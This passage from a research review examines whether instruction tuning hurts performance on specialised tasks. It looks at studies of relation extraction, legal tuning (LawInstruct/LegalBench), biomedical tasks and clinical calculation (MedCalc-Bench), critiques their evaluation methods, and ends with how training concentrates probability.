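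The low scores in the plain format are not evidence of negative transfer, because DeBERTa is a different model with different training, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the T5 base models behind Flan-T5. Flan-T5 may have been much better at relation extraction than its base model even though it scored below DeBERTa.

### Why the question format helped

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains strongly support the rarity explanation, but the new format changed several things at once, and some of their other results fit the explanation poorly.

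Part of Flan-T5's gain came from answering "no relation" less often. On TACRED, the precision of the 11-billion-parameter model fell from 52.1 to 40.6, while its recall rose from 47.9 to 82.9. Dividing recall by precision shows how many relations the model proposed for each one in the data:

$$\frac{R}{P} = \frac{\text{correct} / \text{relations in the data}}{\text{correct} / \text{relations proposed}} = \frac{\text{relations proposed}}{\text{relations in the data}}$$

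This ratio was 0.92 in the plain format and 2.04 in the question format, so the model went from proposing slightly too few relations to proposing about twice as many as there were. F1 rose because the extra correct answers outweighed the false ones. Rewording the "no relation" option might have had a similar effect without any help from practice at question answering. But proposing more relations doesn't explain the whole gain, because on SemEval, the one dataset unrelated to TACRED, the same model improved in both precision and recall, as text-davinci-003 did on TACRED.

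The wording of the options also mattered. On TACRED, text-davinci-003 scored 48.1 with the plain format. With the question format, it scored 56.6 and 59.4 using two sets of carefully written options, but only 48.7 and 50.1 using two sets made directly from the label names. All four sets used the same multiple-choice form, so if familiarity with that form were the main cause of the gains, the options made from label names should have helped more than they did.

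Adding an explanatory sentence beside each label in the plain format was not enough either. Text-davinci-003 rose only to 49.8, and text-davinci-002 fell from 43.7 to 39.8. These explanations used "Entity 1" and "Entity 2" where the question format used the actual names, so the names may explain the difference between the two formats. No experiment tested the names and the letter answers separately.

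Recasting the problem as entailment, another common task, lowered the score. The researchers asked text-davinci-003 whether the sentence entailed each possible relation, which is how DeBERTa did the task. It averaged 35.0, compared with 47.6 in the plain format. Entailment is common in public mixtures, and FLAN's had a cluster for it. Zhang and colleagues blame the cut-off they used for "no relation" and the fact that the model saw only one relation at a time. Both reasons are plausible, but they concern prompt design, which could also explain why the question format did well.

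In the plain format, adding a few solved examples to the prompt did not make up for a lack of practice. The TACRED score of text-davinci-003 fell from 48.1 zero-shot to 46.2 with examples. In the question format, the examples raised its score from 59.4 to 62.0. Invalid answers can't explain the low plain-format scores, because the researchers restricted this model's output to the listed labels or letters.

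Zhang and colleagues changed only the test prompt, so they did not directly test the effect of a task's rarity in the tuning data. A direct test would require tuning copies of one base model on mixtures that differ only in their share of relation extraction or question answering, then testing each copy in both formats.

### A gain without instruction tuning

Zhang and colleagues count code-davinci-002 as an instruction-tuned model, but OpenAI's index lists it as a base model. It still gained 4.1 points from the question format. A model can therefore gain from the format without instruction tuning, which weakens the claim that the format helps because instruction tuning trained models on similar tasks.

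Rarity in the pretraining text could still matter. The web contains many multiple-choice questions and probably few sentences labelled "per:cities_of_residence", so a base model may also handle the question format better. On this view, the cause is mainly in the pretraining text, and changing the task mixture is only one way to compensate for it.

The index also permits a comparison that Zhang and colleagues did not make. It lists text-davinci-002 as a tuned version of code-davinci-002. If tuning mostly provides practice at question answering, it should widen the gap between the two formats. Writing $F$ for the average F1 in each case, the widening is

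$$\big(F_{\text{question}}^{\text{tuned}} - F_{\text{plain}}^{\text{tuned}}\big) - \big(F_{\text{question}}^{\text{base}} - F_{\text{plain}}^{\text{base}}\big) = 2.7 - 4.1 = -1.4$$

Tuning raised the plain score by 3.4 points and the question score by 2.0, so the gap narrowed by 1.4 points. A change that small could easily be chance with samples of this size, but it does not support the rarity explanation.

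This pair also shows no negative transfer on average. In the plain format, the tuned model beat its base model on all four datasets. In the question format, it scored lower on two, by 1.0 and 1.7 points. The comparison probably favours the tuned model, because the researchers chose their prompts by testing them on text-davinci-002. OpenAI tuned that model on written demonstrations and highly rated model answers, so the result may not hold for models tuned on a mixture of public datasets, as Flan-T5 was.

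The question format helped text-davinci-002 but hurt text-davinci-001. Zhang and colleagues describe text-davinci-001 as an earlier model without strong instruction tuning, but the index lists the same tuning method for both. The different results could be due to text-davinci-001's older base model, or to differences in tuning data, if there were any. Flan-T5 gained the most, but plain T5 has still not been tested in both formats.

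### Adding legal tasks to the mixture

Changing the tuning mixture tests the effect of rarity more directly than changing the prompt does. Only 10 of the more than 1,600 tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions concern law. In *LawInstruct*, Niklaus, Zheng and colleagues (2024) wrote instructions for 58 legal datasets covering tasks such as summarising court cases, answering legal questions and classifying contract clauses.

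The researchers started from Flan-T5 and continued supervised tuning for 2,000 steps of 64 examples each, drawing half from the legal datasets and half from Flan-T5's general mixture. They used no preference tuning or reinforcement learning. The main runs used only the English datasets with licences that allow commercial use. They compared the results with Flan-T5, which already had general instruction tuning, rather than with the original T5.

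The test was LegalBench, a collection of 162 tasks that includes interpreting contracts, spotting legal issues and applying rules to facts. The table shows the average over its five categories.

| Size of Flan-T5 | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 80 million | 25.3 | 34.9 | +9.6 |
| Base, 250 million | 29.9 | 44.9 | +15.0 |
| XL, 3 billion | 50.1 | 58.1 | +8.0 |
| XXL, 11 billion | 31.3 | 59.6 | +28.3 |

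The largest gain, at XXL size, is the least trustworthy, because LegalBench had reported a score of 60.1 for the same model without any legal tuning, slightly above the 59.6 that Niklaus and colleagues reached with legal tuning. They investigated the discrepancy at length and suspect that the two groups converted and ran the model's weights differently. At XL size the two baselines nearly agree, at 50.1 and 51.9, so a gain of six to eight points there is more credible.

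These scores also seem to include LegalBench tasks built from datasets that were in the tuning data. Niklaus and colleagues prepared two stricter versions of the test. Removing every task built from a dataset in the tuning data left 61 tasks, and removing every task similar to one in the tuning data left 97. Only the 97-task version is limited to new task types.

### Legal data or more general tuning?

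Niklaus and colleagues tested how much of the gain came from the legal data by tuning Flan-T5 further on legal tasks alone, on the general mixture alone, or on equal parts of both. The averages for this experiment leave out overlapping tasks, so the starting scores differ from those above.

| Size | Flan-T5 | Legal tasks only | General tasks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20.8 | 11.1 | 32.8 | 31.5 |
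| Base | 31.4 | 20.9 | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| XL | 48.3 | 46.2 | 57.0 | 59.1 |
| XXL | 33.5 | 53.1 | 60.4 | 60.0 |

Most of the improvement came from additional general tuning. At Base size, it added 8.6 points, and replacing half of it with legal tasks added another 4.1. At XL size, the gains were 8.7 and 2.1 points. At the other two sizes, the mixture with legal tasks did slightly worse than general tuning alone. A shortage of legal tasks therefore explains only a small part of Flan-T5's low scores.

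The large benefit from general tuning is surprising because Flan-T5 had already trained on a similar mixture. Further training may have fixed a problem with how the model ran or answered in this setup. The low XXL baseline is consistent with that explanation, but Niklaus and colleagues did not test it.

Tuning on legal tasks alone lowered the score at three of the four model sizes, by about ten points in the two smallest. This is negative transfer relative to Flan-T5, which was tuned on fewer tasks. Niklaus and colleagues suggest that the new instructions differed too much in form from those in the Flan mixture. The small models may also have forgotten part of their earlier tuning, which would explain why mixing general tasks back in prevented the loss. *ArgInstruct* (2025) found that mixing in general tasks gave a similar advantage on unseen argumentation tasks.

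Scores could fall even on tasks built from a dataset that was in the tuning mixture. In the main XL run, scores on tasks from CUAD, a collection of annotated contracts, were around ten points lower on average than Flan-T5's. The legal mixture used CUAD to train the model to write questions and answers about contracts, whereas LegalBench uses it for a different kind of task with very different instructions. For two other contract collections, MAUD and ContractNLI, the tuning and test instructions were more alike, and scores rose.

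Niklaus and colleagues suggest that negative transfer from the CUAD instructions may explain the result. Tuning again without the CUAD tasks would test this, but they do not report such a run. The result is consistent with Siboni and Rostami's 2026 finding that examples from the same research papers could help or harm an unseen task, depending on what the model had to do in them. Including tasks from a field is evidently not enough if they are the wrong kinds of task.

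Legal tuning did not lower the average MMLU score at any model size, so it did not cause a general loss of knowledge. The XL model improved in most subjects but got worse in several scientific ones and in parts of the humanities, including formal logic. Its largest fall was in machine learning and its largest rise was in high-school computer science. These subjects are closely related, so some of the changes may be noise.

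### Did general tuning help with law?

Niklaus and colleagues gave T5 and Flan-T5 the same 2,000 steps of mixed legal and general tuning. Comparing the two models comes close to testing whether general instruction tuning helps or harms legal performance, though they did not report LegalBench scores for untuned T5.

| Size | Started from T5 | Started from Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 29.5 | 31.5 |
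| Base | 36.2 | 44.1 |
| XL | 40.3 | 59.1 |
| XXL | 51.4 | 60.0 |

Earlier general tuning improved the model's performance on legal tasks after further training, and the improvement was statistically significant at every size except Small. This is the opposite of negative transfer, even though the earlier mixture contained hardly any law. Some of Flan-T5's lead must come from having had more training overall, since 2,000 steps is a short course of tuning for a base model.

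Further pretraining on legal text did not reliably improve results. Before the mixed tuning, Niklaus and colleagues trained some copies of Flan-T5 further on a large corpus of English legal documents. This raised the Small model's final LegalBench score from 34.9 to 39.3, made almost no difference for the Base and XXL models, and lowered the XL model's score from 58.1 to 55.9. They suggest that larger models may have retained more from their original pretraining. But they also changed the training objective and the input length between the two stages, and either change could have reduced the benefit.

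### Tuned models on biomedical tasks

Biomedical text shows the same contrast between common and rare task types as the relation-extraction study. In *A Zero-shot and Few-shot Study of Instruction-Finetuned Large Language Models*, Labrak, Rouvier and Dufour (2023) tested four models on 13 clinical and biomedical tasks. Flan-UL2 (a 20-billion-parameter relative of Flan-T5), Tk-Instruct (3 billion) and Alpaca (7 billion) had only supervised instruction tuning, while ChatGPT also had reinforcement learning from human feedback.

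The comparison model, PubMedBERT, has 110 million parameters. It was pretrained on biomedical articles and then fine-tuned separately on each test task. The table shows zero-shot scores for the four tuned models on five of the tasks. Scores are accuracy in the first three rows and F1 in the last two.

| Task | ChatGPT | Flan-UL2 | Tk-Instruct | Alpaca | PubMedBERT, trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
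| Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | 89.2 | 91.0 | 88.1 | 79.1 | 73.4 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 90.1 | 87.0 | 55.3 | 24.9 | 74.2 |
| Links between genes and diseases (GAD) | 47.8 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 51.1 | 79.8 |
| Traits of cancer (HoC) | 62.2 | 56.4 | 50.8 | 1.2 | 82.8 |
| Topics of COVID-19 articles (LitCovid) | 67.2 | 51.5 | 36.4 | 1.6 | 90.6 |

The tuned models often beat PubMedBERT at answering questions but were far behind in classification and relation extraction. Rarity in the tuning mixture would produce this pattern, but so could the choice of PubMedBERT for comparison, because it is a small model that is well suited to sorting texts into categories and may hold too few facts to answer questions well. The study shows weak transfer on some tasks, but it can't show negative transfer because it included no base models.

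The HoC task is to identify which biological traits of cancer a text describes. The immediate cause of Alpaca's score of 1.2 is that it gave every text in the test set the same label, "evading growth suppressors". Because Alpaca failed to do the task at all, the score is little evidence of what it could recognise in individual texts.

With five solved examples in the prompt, Alpaca's scores rose to 38.8 on HoC and 64.1 on LitCovid. Labrak and colleagues suspect that its tuning data contained few similar instructions, so it needed examples to identify the task. That is a reasonable guess, but Alpaca could also have gained a great deal by copying labels from the prompt. Their system chose the five training examples most similar to each test text, and similar texts often have the same label.

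Another result strengthens this concern. On Evidence Inference, a set of questions about the findings of clinical trials, Alpaca scored 32.5 zero-shot and 94.2 with five examples, far above the 65.5 that PubMedBERT scored after training on the task. The chosen examples may have given away answers. Testing both Alpaca and its base model, LLaMA, with randomly chosen examples would show how much of the improvement came from understanding the task and whether tuning caused the zero-shot failure. The studies of clinical calculation in a later section do include base models.

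### A comparison with biomedical base models

*How Important is Domain Specificity in Language Models and Instruction Finetuning* (Brokman and Kavuluru, 2024) has the most useful controls of the biomedical studies. It tested base and tuned versions of the same models on relation extraction, and separately tested models pretrained on biomedical text. None of the models had preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

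Their version of the task was harder than the one Zhang and colleagues used. The model received text with no entities marked and had to write sentences naming both the entities and the relation between them. An answer counted only if every entity matched the reference exactly. All the models first trained on 16, 64 or all of the examples for a dataset, so the test measures how well tuned models learn a specialised task, not their zero-shot performance.

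The table compares T5 with Flan-T5 at three sizes, and BART with In-BoXBART, an existing version of BART tuned on 32 biomedical tasks. Each figure is the tuned model's F1 score minus its base model's. CDR concerns diseases caused by chemicals, and DCE concerns drugs given in combination.

| Tuned model | CDR, 16 examples | CDR, 64 | CDR, all | DCE, 16 examples | DCE, 64 | DCE, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
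| Flan-T5-Small | +0.6 | +1.9 | +7.7 | −11.8 | +2.7 | +1.3 |
| Flan-T5-Base | +0.2 | +3.3 | +2.2 | 0.0 | −5.5 | −6.2 |
| Flan-T5-Large | +2.0 | +0.7 | −0.4 | +1.7 | +2.7 | +1.3 |
| In-BoXBART | +3.8 | +1.5 | +0.3 | +1.5 | −3.9 | +6.6 |

Brokman and Kavuluru conclude that instruction tuning consistently improved performance when the models trained on only 16 or 64 examples. Their results support this for CDR, where all eight differences are positive, but not for DCE, where three of the eight are negative and one is zero. Across Flan-T5's 12 comparisons at these training sizes, the average change is about −0.1 points, mostly because of one loss of 11.8 points.

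Unlike the losses to DeBERTa and PubMedBERT, these losses are negative transfer relative to a base model, but they don't form a clear pattern. Flan-T5-Base lost six points on DCE with the full training set, while the smaller and larger versions gained slightly. The DCE test set has only 272 examples, so one unusual training run could produce such a difference. On two other datasets, one on drug-drug interactions and one on chemical-protein interactions, most differences were within about a point.

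In-BoXBART, tuned on 32 biomedical tasks, gained about as much as Flan-T5, tuned on a general mixture of more than 1,800. If rarity were the main obstacle, the biomedical mixture should have had a clear advantage. Brokman and Kavuluru take the similar gains from far fewer tasks as a sign that biomedical tasks are more useful per task and that a larger biomedical mixture could do better. The comparison is indirect, though, because the two models were built on different base models. In-BoXBART was also trained to find the chemicals and diseases in CDR itself, which may explain some of its advantage on that dataset.

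Pretraining on biomedical text was usually less helpful than tuning. SciFive, a biomedical version of T5, did worse than ordinary T5 in almost every comparison. At the largest size, after training on 64 CDR examples, SciFive scored 5.9 and T5 scored 37.7. SciFive had scored 22.7 with 16 examples, so part of the gap probably comes from unstable training rather than what it had learned about biomedicine. BioBART, a biomedical version of BART, did much better than BART on CDR with 16 examples (29.0 against 17.6 at the smaller size), but had no consistent advantage on the other datasets. Brokman and Kavuluru suggest that general pretraining may use more text and give models a broader command of English, which relation extraction needs even when the text is about drugs.

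## Do recent base models really beat tuned ones at clinical calculation?

Few studies of specialised fields test a tuned model against its own base model. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared eight base models, from 0.6 billion to one trillion parameters, with their tuned versions on clinical calculation and school mathematics. It reported that the base models often did better.

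The tuned versions are the ones that developers released for general use. These have typically had preference tuning or reinforcement learning as well as instruction tuning, so a lower score than the base model's is evidence about post-training as a whole. Most of the developers have not published their full task mixtures, so the models may have seen clinical calculation in training, even though it is a specialised task.

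### The clinical test

The clinical questions come from *MedCalc-Bench*, a benchmark that Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024) built around 55 calculators popular with doctors. Of these, 36 apply an equation (for example, to estimate kidney function) and 19 add up points under a set of rules (to rate the risk of a blood clot, say). Each of the 1,047 questions gives a patient note and asks for one value. The model has to supply the formula, find the right numbers in the note and do the arithmetic.

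One note gives a total cholesterol of 215, an HDL cholesterol of 10 and triglycerides of 385, all in milligrams per decilitre, and the question asks for LDL cholesterol:

$$\text{LDL} = 215 - 10 - \frac{385}{5} = 128$$

GPT-4 used the right formula and numbers but gave the result as 142. It got no credit because the answer had to be within 5 per cent of the reference, between 121.6 and 134.4. This tolerance applies to most numerical answers, but point scores and dates must match exactly.

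Khandekar and colleagues got their best results with chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before answering. Prompted this way, GPT-4 scored 37.9 per cent without a solved example and 50.9 per cent with one.

Munjal and colleagues also used chain-of-thought prompts, but they gave each model 20 attempts at each question and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. The table shows the percentage of questions solved by this measure, called Pass@20.

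| Model | Base, no example | Tuned, no example | Base, one example | Tuned, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 42.69 | 30.37 | 52.05 | 57.02 |
| SmolLM-3B | 61.89 | 39.26 | 44.79 | 43.74 |
| Llama3-3B | 62.08 | 28.94 | 46.42 | 34.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.05 | 56.83 | 72.40 | 67.81 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.11 | 60.17 | 79.08 | 76.22 |
| Llama3-70B | 51.67 | 44.89 | 61.60 | 42.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 62.99 | 65.81 | 78.99 | 74.79 |
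| Kimi-K2 | 76.22 | 70.11 | 89.40 | 74.79 |

The base model scores higher in six of the eight pairs without an example, and in seven with one. The two exceptions without an example are Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.1, where the tuned version scores higher. With this many questions, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about two points, so DeepSeek-V3.1's 2.8-point gain could be luck, but Kimi-K2's six-point loss probably isn't. The design of the test is a bigger problem for the comparison than chance.

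### How 20 attempts reward variety

Suppose a single attempt at question $i$ has probability $p_i$ of being right. If the attempts are independent, then over $N$ questions

$$\text{Pass@20} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big( 1 - (1 - p_i)^{20} \big)$$

whereas ordinary accuracy is just the average of the $p_i$. Imagine a consistent model that always solves 60 of 100 questions and never solves the other 40. It scores 60 per cent on one attempt and still 60 per cent on 20. An erratic model with a 10 per cent chance on every question scores 10 per cent on one attempt, but $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88 per cent, on 20. The erratic model wins on Pass@20 although it would be far worse to rely on.

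Munjal and colleagues generated the attempts in ways that made the base models erratic and the tuned models consistent. For base models they used chain-of-thought decoding, which starts each attempt with a different one of the most likely first tokens. For tuned models they used ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises every token's probability to the power $1/T$, here 20, and rescales the results. If two tokens have probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, this changes the odds between them from 3:2 to about 3,300:1. The choice of token still varies only when the top candidates are nearly tied, so many of the 20 attempts must have been almost the same.

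For the tuned Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, the extra attempts seem to have added little. Khandekar and colleagues gave the model one attempt per question and measured 35.5 per cent without an example and 39.5 per cent with one. The study that used 20 attempts measured 44.9 and 42.5 per cent. When the prompt asked for an answer without reasoning, the model scored 20.8 per cent with one attempt and 21.8 per cent with 20. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different releases of the model and different software.

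Variety helps most when there are few possible answers. One of the calculators, the PERC rule for blood clots in the lung, counts how many of eight criteria a patient meets, so the answer is a whole number from 0 to 8. A program that guessed at random among those nine numbers would hit the right one within 20 attempts with probability

$$1 - \left(\frac{8}{9}\right)^{20} \approx 0.91$$

The PERC rule belongs to a group of three diagnostic calculators. The base Qwen3-0.6B solved 93.3 per cent of the questions on that group without an example, whereas GPT-4 had solved 28.3 per cent with a single attempt. A model with 0.6 billion parameters is very unlikely to be better at diagnosis than GPT-4, and the same small model solved only 30.3 per cent of the laboratory questions, where guessing helps much less. Across all eight pairs, the tuned models trailed the base models by an average of 22 points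 on the diagnostic questions and only 4 on the laboratory ones.

A large part of the base models' lead probably comes from the variety of their answers. Post-training may reduce that variety, as the next section describes, but a temperature of 0.05 would suppress it in any model. Munjal and colleagues report only Pass@20, so their results don't show whether the tuned models would win on a single attempt.

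They also infer that tuned models depend more than base models on the structure of the prompt. The tuned Llama3-70B's score rose from 21.78 to 44.89 when the prompt asked for reasoning, while its base model scored 51.67 either way. But all eight base models have identical scores in both settings, in every category of question, so the figures appear to come from a single set of runs. The base models were also always run with chain-of-thought decoding, which is meant to bring out reasoning even when the prompt does not ask for it.

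### School mathematics and the choice of grader

The gaps are also large on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without examples in the prompt, seven of the eight base models beat their tuned versions. The base Llama3-70B solved 90.82 per cent of problems within 20 attempts, while the tuned version solved 58.15 per cent. With eight solved examples, the tuned Llama3-70B rose to 91.51 per cent, and the tuned model led in half of the pairs. Munjal and colleagues take this as a sign that tuned models rely on particular prompting patterns rather than on reasoning.

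Comparing the tuned models casts doubt on that reading. Without examples, the tuned Qwen3-0.6B scored 84.84 per cent and the tuned Kimi-K2 scored 67.63 per cent, although Kimi-K2 is more than a thousand times larger. With eight examples, Kimi-K2 led by ten points. The low scores without examples therefore probably reflect something other than mathematical skill, perhaps the format of the models' answers.

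The study collected answers from tuned and base models differently. Tuned models had to return their reasoning and a short answer in JSON, a strict data format, and a program repaired faulty output where it could. Base models wrote freely, and a separate small language model then picked out the first final answer it found. A correct answer could therefore be lost at different points in the two procedures. A later section covers whether better prompting can recover what tuned models seem to have lost.

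Even the program that compares an answer with the reference can create a gap. On Math-500, a set of 500 harder problems, Munjal and colleagues scored the same output with two graders:

| Model | Base, standard grader | Tuned, standard grader | Base, Math Verify | Tuned, Math Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.8 | 73.4 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.8 | 78.0 | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 52.6 | 59.8 | 53.2 | 56.8 |
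| Kimi-K2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 89.0 | 88.6 |

A gap of 10.8 points shrank to 0.8 for Qwen3-14B, and a gap of 12.4 points disappeared for Qwen3-8B. Neither grader is reliable. In examples that Munjal and colleagues checked by hand, one grader rejected a correct fraction because the model had used a different typesetting command, and both rejected the answer "C" because the reference had the letter in brackets.

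On Math-500, tuning mostly helped or made little difference, even though the base models had the same advantage in variety. The study also tested models on maths problems altered so that familiar solution methods fail. On these, Qwen3-14B's score fell from 78.0 to 39.8 per cent with the standard grader, but only from 84.4 to 68.1 per cent with Math Verify. The appendix gives these scores for four tuned models but none of their base models, so we can't conclude from them that tuning made the models more brittle.

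### Scores that look like copying errors

Some of the base models' clinical scores are probably mistakes. With no example in the prompt, the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B have identical scores in six of the seven question categories and differ by only two questions out of 240 in the seventh. Two models from different developers are unlikely to agree this closely by chance.

Other results make these scores look too high. Both 3-billion-parameter base models beat the base Llama3-70B by ten points, yet on GSM8K that model beat the 3-billion-parameter Llama base by 34. Adding a solved example to the prompt lowered the scores of both 3-billion-parameter models by more than 15 points, but raised the score of every base model with 8 billion parameters or more.

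The base Qwen3-0.6B with one example also has the same score in every category as the base Qwen3-8B with no example. At least one of these two sets of scores is probably wrong, so the apparent win for the tuned Qwen3-8B is in doubt too.

If we leave out the doubtful scores, five comparisons without an example remain, and the base model is still ahead in four of them, by 6 to 12 points. The errors therefore did not create the overall pattern, but they do affect the largest loss in the table of clinical scores, the 33 points for Llama3-3B. No corrected version of the paper seems to have appeared. Its public record, as archived on 23 January 2026, listed only the original of 19 January.

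### Errors in the answer key

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, estimate that at least 27 per cent of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong or belong to questions that can't be answered from the note. They had a language model with web search and a code interpreter recompute every answer five times, and accepted a new answer when at least four runs agreed. Physicians then answered 50 of the most disputed questions. Their answers matched the new ones in 74 per cent of cases and the original ones in 20 per cent. Because these questions were among the most disputed, the 20 per cent is a poor guide to the accuracy of the original answers across the whole benchmark.

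If the 27 per cent estimate is right, a model that always gave the medically correct answer would score at most about 73 per cent. The base Kimi-K2 scored 76.2 without an example and 89.4 with one, and several other models passed 73 with an example. Some of their points must then come from matching wrong reference answers. A solved example could teach a model the benchmark's faulty version of a rule. Base models also get another undeserved advantage, because 20 varied attempts are more likely to match a wrong reference answer than 20 repetitions of the correct one.

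The test also measures memory for formulas at least as much as clinical judgement. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) found over 20 errors in the benchmark's calculator programs and tested models with each calculator's specification added to the prompt. This raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a post-trained model, from 52 to 82 per cent. On a quarter of the questions, the accuracy of its successor, GLM-4.7, rose from 36 to 86 per cent. GLM-4.6V may have done some of its arithmetic by running code, but it could run code with both prompts, so the gain still comes mainly from the formulas in the specifications.

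This suggests testing base and tuned pairs with and without the formula in the prompt. If a tuned model trails its base model only when it has to recall the formula, post-training may have damaged its memory of formulas. If it trails just as far when given the formula, something else must explain the gap. Munjal and colleagues did not run such a test, and Krohn-Grimberghe tested no base models.

### Is a base model's output an answer?

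A base model's wrong answer may reflect a lack of ability, or it may just be a plausible continuation of the text. Chan and colleagues call this the instruction-following confound. They argue that it undermines conclusions about how well base models reason, and that instruction tuning is partly a way of controlling for it.

The confound normally lowers a base model's score. Khandekar and colleagues tested MEDITRON, a medical model with 70 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. It scored 0.4 per cent with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and 26.3 per cent when the prompt included one solved example. They attribute the first score to the model's poor ability to follow instructions. But the example also supplied the formula, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from showing the model how to present its answer.

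By this argument, the base models in the study by Munjal and colleagues should have been at a disadvantage. The varied attempts and separate answer extraction were partly meant to remove that disadvantage, which was a reasonable aim. But the tuned models did not get the same varied attempts, which gave the base models a different advantage.

The confound also affects how to interpret a success. If one of 20 continuations contains the right score, the model can produce that score but wouldn't necessarily give it as its final answer. Chan and colleagues recommend studying reasoning mainly in tuned models. They regard solved examples as an imperfect control, because a base model may copy the examples' format or label frequencies without doing the task.

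They accept that base-model scores help developers predict performance after post-training, but they object to what researchers infer about reasoning. Someone who only wants to know which model gives more correct answers can still compare base and tuned models, as long as both are tested the same way.

### Two benchmarks that read probabilities directly

Researchers can avoid the problems of sampling and extraction by reading the probabilities a model assigns to fixed options. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) did this in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* for statistics about the US population. A typical question asks whether a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana, with "yes" and "no" as lettered options. If the model gives the letter for "yes" a probability of 0.01 and the letter for "no" 0.03, its estimate is 0.01 out of 0.04, or 25 per cent. The researchers compared these estimates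 with national surveys. They also used a second method, in which the model picked a range of percentages.

Let $D_{\text{model}}$ be the average distance between the model's probabilities and the real ones, and $D_{\text{naive}}$ the distance for a guess that uses no knowledge of how the answer varies, such as giving every option the same probability. The score is

$$S = 100 \times \max\left(1 - \frac{D_{\text{model}}}{D_{\text{naive}}},\ 0\right)$$

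Plečko and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 94 tasks that describe a person by two to five traits. Depending on the family, the tuned version had either supervised tuning alone or supervised tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In every family, the tuned version did at least as well as the base model on average, but it sometimes did worse on individual tasks, mostly in the DeepSeek and Gemma 3 families.

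This is only weak evidence against a general loss on specialised questions. All the models did badly. The best of the main models averaged 33 out of 100 on these tasks, and Plečko and colleagues note that scores would be close to zero if the naive guess were the national average for each question. The formula turns negative scores into zero, so it can't show a loss on a task where the base model already scored zero. Lettered options may also favour tuned models, which have had more practice with that format.

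A grammar test gives the opposite impression. *QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,761 pairs of sentences in Quebec French, one correct and one with a single error, covering 20 points of grammar. A model passes a pair if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability per token. For ordinary negation, the paper reports that the base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 96.49 per cent and the tuned version 85.09 per cent.

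The results table in the same paper gives 94.74 and 89.47 per cent for the same two models on the same 114 sentence pairs. By these figures the tuned model got 6 fewer pairs right, compared with 13 fewer by the first account. Negation was also one of the tuned model's worst results. In the table, the tuned model was better on eight points of grammar, equal on two and worse on ten, with an average loss of about half a percentage point.

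Beauchemin and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop on negation but tested neither. Post-training may have overwritten some grammatical knowledge, or training mostly in English may have made the model less suited to a test in French. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't show that instruction tuning caused the drop.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of clinical calculation would generate answers from both models in the same way. It would report accuracy on a single attempt, which matters most to a doctor who asks once, and separately report Pass@20, which measures what a model can produce with many tries. The best temperature may differ between the models, so researchers could choose one for each using separate questions, or report results for both over the same range of temperatures.

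A fair comparison would give each model its own prompt, the best one found with the same amount of effort, because a tuned model is trained with a chat template and a base model usually needs solved examples. The same procedure should extract answers from all the output, and people should check a sample of the answers it rejects. Separate results for questions with few possible answers would show how much guessing contributes.

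The questions need corrected reference answers, and researchers should ask each one once with the formula and once without. To find out whether instruction tuning causes a loss, they would also have to test the model after each stage of post-training, which is possible with the released versions of Olmo 3. For other models, tuning a copy of the base model only on a known task mixture would allow a cleaner test than using the developer's finished model.

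## Why do tuned models do worse when the right answer is a probability distribution?

Unlike a clinical calculation, some tasks have several possible answers, and a model should give each one with the right probability. A forecast should show how likely each outcome is, and repeated requests for a story should produce varied stories. Post-training mostly favours one approved answer to each prompt, which can teach a model to put nearly all its probability on a single answer.

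Always choosing the most probable answer helps when only one answer is right. Suppose a model faces many two-option questions, assigns one option a probability of 70 per cent each time, and that option is right 70 per cent of the time. Sampling from these probabilities gets 58 per cent of the questions right (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while always choosing the more probable option gets 70 per cent right. But if the task is to simulate a climate with rain on 70 days in 100, always answering "rain" leaves out every dry day.

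### How training concentrates probability

For a given prompt, let $q(y)$ be the share of supervised tuning examples with answer $y$, and $p(y)$ the probability the model gives that answer. The average loss is

$$-\sum_y q(y) \log p(y)$$

and it is lowest when $p$ equals $q$. If the data contain one answer per prompt, the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of it. If they contain "rain" 70 times and "dry" 30 times, the loss is lowest at 70/30. Supervised tuning therefore has no built-in preference for a single answer. It concentrates probability when the data do, and the model may carry that certainty over to prompts that call for variety.

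Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, $\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)$, where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. The highest value comes from giving all the probability to the best-scoring answer, even if another is almost as good. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this only opposes the pressure and needs careful adjustment. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best solution is

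$$p(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If two answers start out equally likely and receive rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, a penalty strength of 0.05 leaves them with probabilities of 88 and 12 per cent. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference tuning, is designed to reach a solution of the same form.

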